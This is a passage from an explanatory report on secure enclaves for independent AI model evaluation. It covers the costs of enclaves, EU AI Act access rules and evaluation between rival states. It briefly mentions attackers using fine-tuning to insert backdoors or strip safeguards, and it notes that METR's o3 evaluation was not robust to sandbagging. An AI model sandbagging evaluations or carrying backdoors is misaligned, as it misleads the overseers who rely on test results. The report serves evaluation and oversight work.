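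The matrix is more useful for deciding what an enclave has to prevent. The taskforce considers write access, which includes fine-tuning, the riskiest kind because an attacker could use it to insert a backdoor or remove safeguards. If the enclave erases the fine-tuned copy after the test, a backdoor in that copy can't reach the company's customers.

Pour Demain and OpenMined argue that enclaves ease the trade-off between deep access and security. Both organisations develop or promote the technology. Their pilots support the claim only for running fixed prompts on a secret model and reading the internals of an open model.

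### Doubts about cost, maturity and need

The main cost is probably skilled staff rather than computing. Confidential mode often adds less than 40% to running time, but a company also needs people who can set up the system, review code and negotiate the release rule. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack staff with experience of such safeguards, and that any they do have may be busy. Common standards would help because the parties would not have to negotiate every evaluation from scratch.

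The technology is also immature. In March 2025, Bucknall and colleagues criticised the GPT-2 rehearsal for running only a benchmark and revealing the model's architecture to the evaluator. The 2026 pilots left both problems for later work. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that tools such as enclaves would probably have to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate before evaluators could rely on them at scale. They also complained that all parties had to be online together, which the separate approvals in the later procedure seem to address.

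The doubt about whether enclaves are needed is harder to answer. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" with existing safeguards, including ordinary interfaces and confidentiality agreements. If a company and its evaluator trust each other, an enclave may add months of engineering for little extra safety.

Secrecy can make the evaluator's work worse. After a 2023 audit by ARC (now METR), Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find concerning behaviour if they had known more about the audit's approach. Bucknall and colleagues mention this objection and reply that the owner could provide more access and information instead of reading the tests, although evaluators would then spend time rediscovering things the owner already knew. That reply is reasonable for tests of dangerous abilities, where an independent result is worth some wasted effort,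 but less convincing for tests of safeguards, because the owner has to learn about the attacks to block them.

An enclave also can't make an unwilling company cooperate. The company may refuse to submit a helpful-only model or insist that only a score leaves the enclave. A company worried about secrecy could agree to more access if an enclave is used, but if it doesn't want an unfavourable result, evaluators need some other source of pressure, such as the law.

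### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate and adversarially test general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. Companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), but Meta has not.

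Signatories to the Code commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Appropriate can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, though this is their own interpretation. They warn that a company may follow best practice, or even the state of the art, and still fall short of the Code. An enclave can provide access at any of the three levels, but none of them requires one.

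The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request documents, run evaluations, order corrections and impose fines on developers of general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

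Under Article 2, the access that the Commission requests has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include:

- the weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs;
- every level of access that the company's employees have.

The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also set a deadline and minimum speed requirements.

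These powers go well beyond AL1, and they also help protect the evaluator's secrets. The Commission may require the company to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. It would still need a way to check that the company had complied. An enclave could help, because attestation can show that the machine loaded the approved software, without the logging.

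A company could grant access through an enclave, since Article 2 neither requires nor excludes one. But a rule that released only a score might count as a technical limit that impedes the evaluation. A slow enclave could also fall below the Commission's minimum speed, especially if the evaluator wants to read activations. The company would do better to propose the enclave before the Commission sets its technical requirements.

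The final rules differ somewhat from the draft of March 2026. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the draft's access to weights and cited METR's test of o3, whose setup METR had called "not robust to sandbagging". Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, also asked for changes:

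| Request | Final rules |
|---|---|
| Experts should declare their interests | Included |
| The Commission should end the appointment of an expert who loses independence | Included as a power, not a duty |
| Access should expressly cover versions without safety mitigations | Not stated, though employee-level access probably covers them |
| The length of an evaluation should reflect the model's complexity and risk | Left to each decision |
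| Experts should wait 12 months before working for a developer | Not among the rules on experts |

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out its evaluations, but must first assess their independence and information security. The AI Office is separately developing a way to score the evaluators that companies bring in. It presented a proposal to 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its response in October, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Reliable scores could make double-blind tests easier to accept, because a model owner who can't see a test has to judge the people who wrote it.

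In its first months of enforcement, the Commission asked companies for information about their safety and security measures. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Such requests do not imply that a company broke the rules, and answering them is much easier than handing over weights. If the Commission asked a foreign company for its weights, the company's government might object to another authority holding a copy. An enclave on the company's own servers could then be a compromise.

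### When the parties are rival states

Suppose state A has a powerful model and state B wants to know whether the model can plan cyberattacks. Neither state will let the other's staff in or send its secrets to a facility the other controls.

| Arrangement | What happens between A and B |
|---|---|
| Ordinary interface with a no-logging contract | B can run tests, but A can read them, and B has little means of enforcing the contract |
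| Special interface | The same, and A would have to offer B a model without refusals |
| Evaluators inside the company | Fails, because A won't admit B's staff |
| Weights in a government or third-party facility | Fails in B's territory; a neutral site works only if both accept it |
| Enclave | Needs no exchange of staff, but one side may control the machine |

The enclave's location matters because the side that hosts the machine could physically attack it. A's engineers might try to read the test or falsify the answers, while B's might try to steal the weights.

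It makes more sense to put the machine in A's territory, because B can replace a stolen test more easily than A can replace the secrecy of its weights. B could write 2,000 questions and use 200 of them in each of ten evaluations, assuming that A learns every question it receives. If the model gets about half right, each score has a standard error of

√(0.25/200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

That is precise enough to detect a large change in ability. But A would gradually learn what kinds of questions B asks, and B could not use any question that would help A build a weapon.

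Both states also have to trust the chip maker. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so a rival of the United States may suspect that the US government could obtain their signing keys and forge an attestation report. B could insist on a chip made in its own country, but A would then worry that the chip could secretly send out the weights. Running the test on both chips, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest for audits, would not solve this, because A's weights would still be on B's chip.

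Even a perfect enclave would not show that A had submitted its most capable model. B could compare the model in the enclave with a commercial version, but it could not check a secret military model this way. Inspectors in A's laboratories could look for other versions, but A has refused to admit them.

A jointly guarded site in a neutral country would protect against the physical attacks. Each state could watch the machine while the enclave kept the weights and the test encrypted. Both states would have to drop their refusal to use a facility outside their own control, and A would have to send encrypted weights abroad. They would still need to agree on a chip, and B would still have to trust A to bring the right model.
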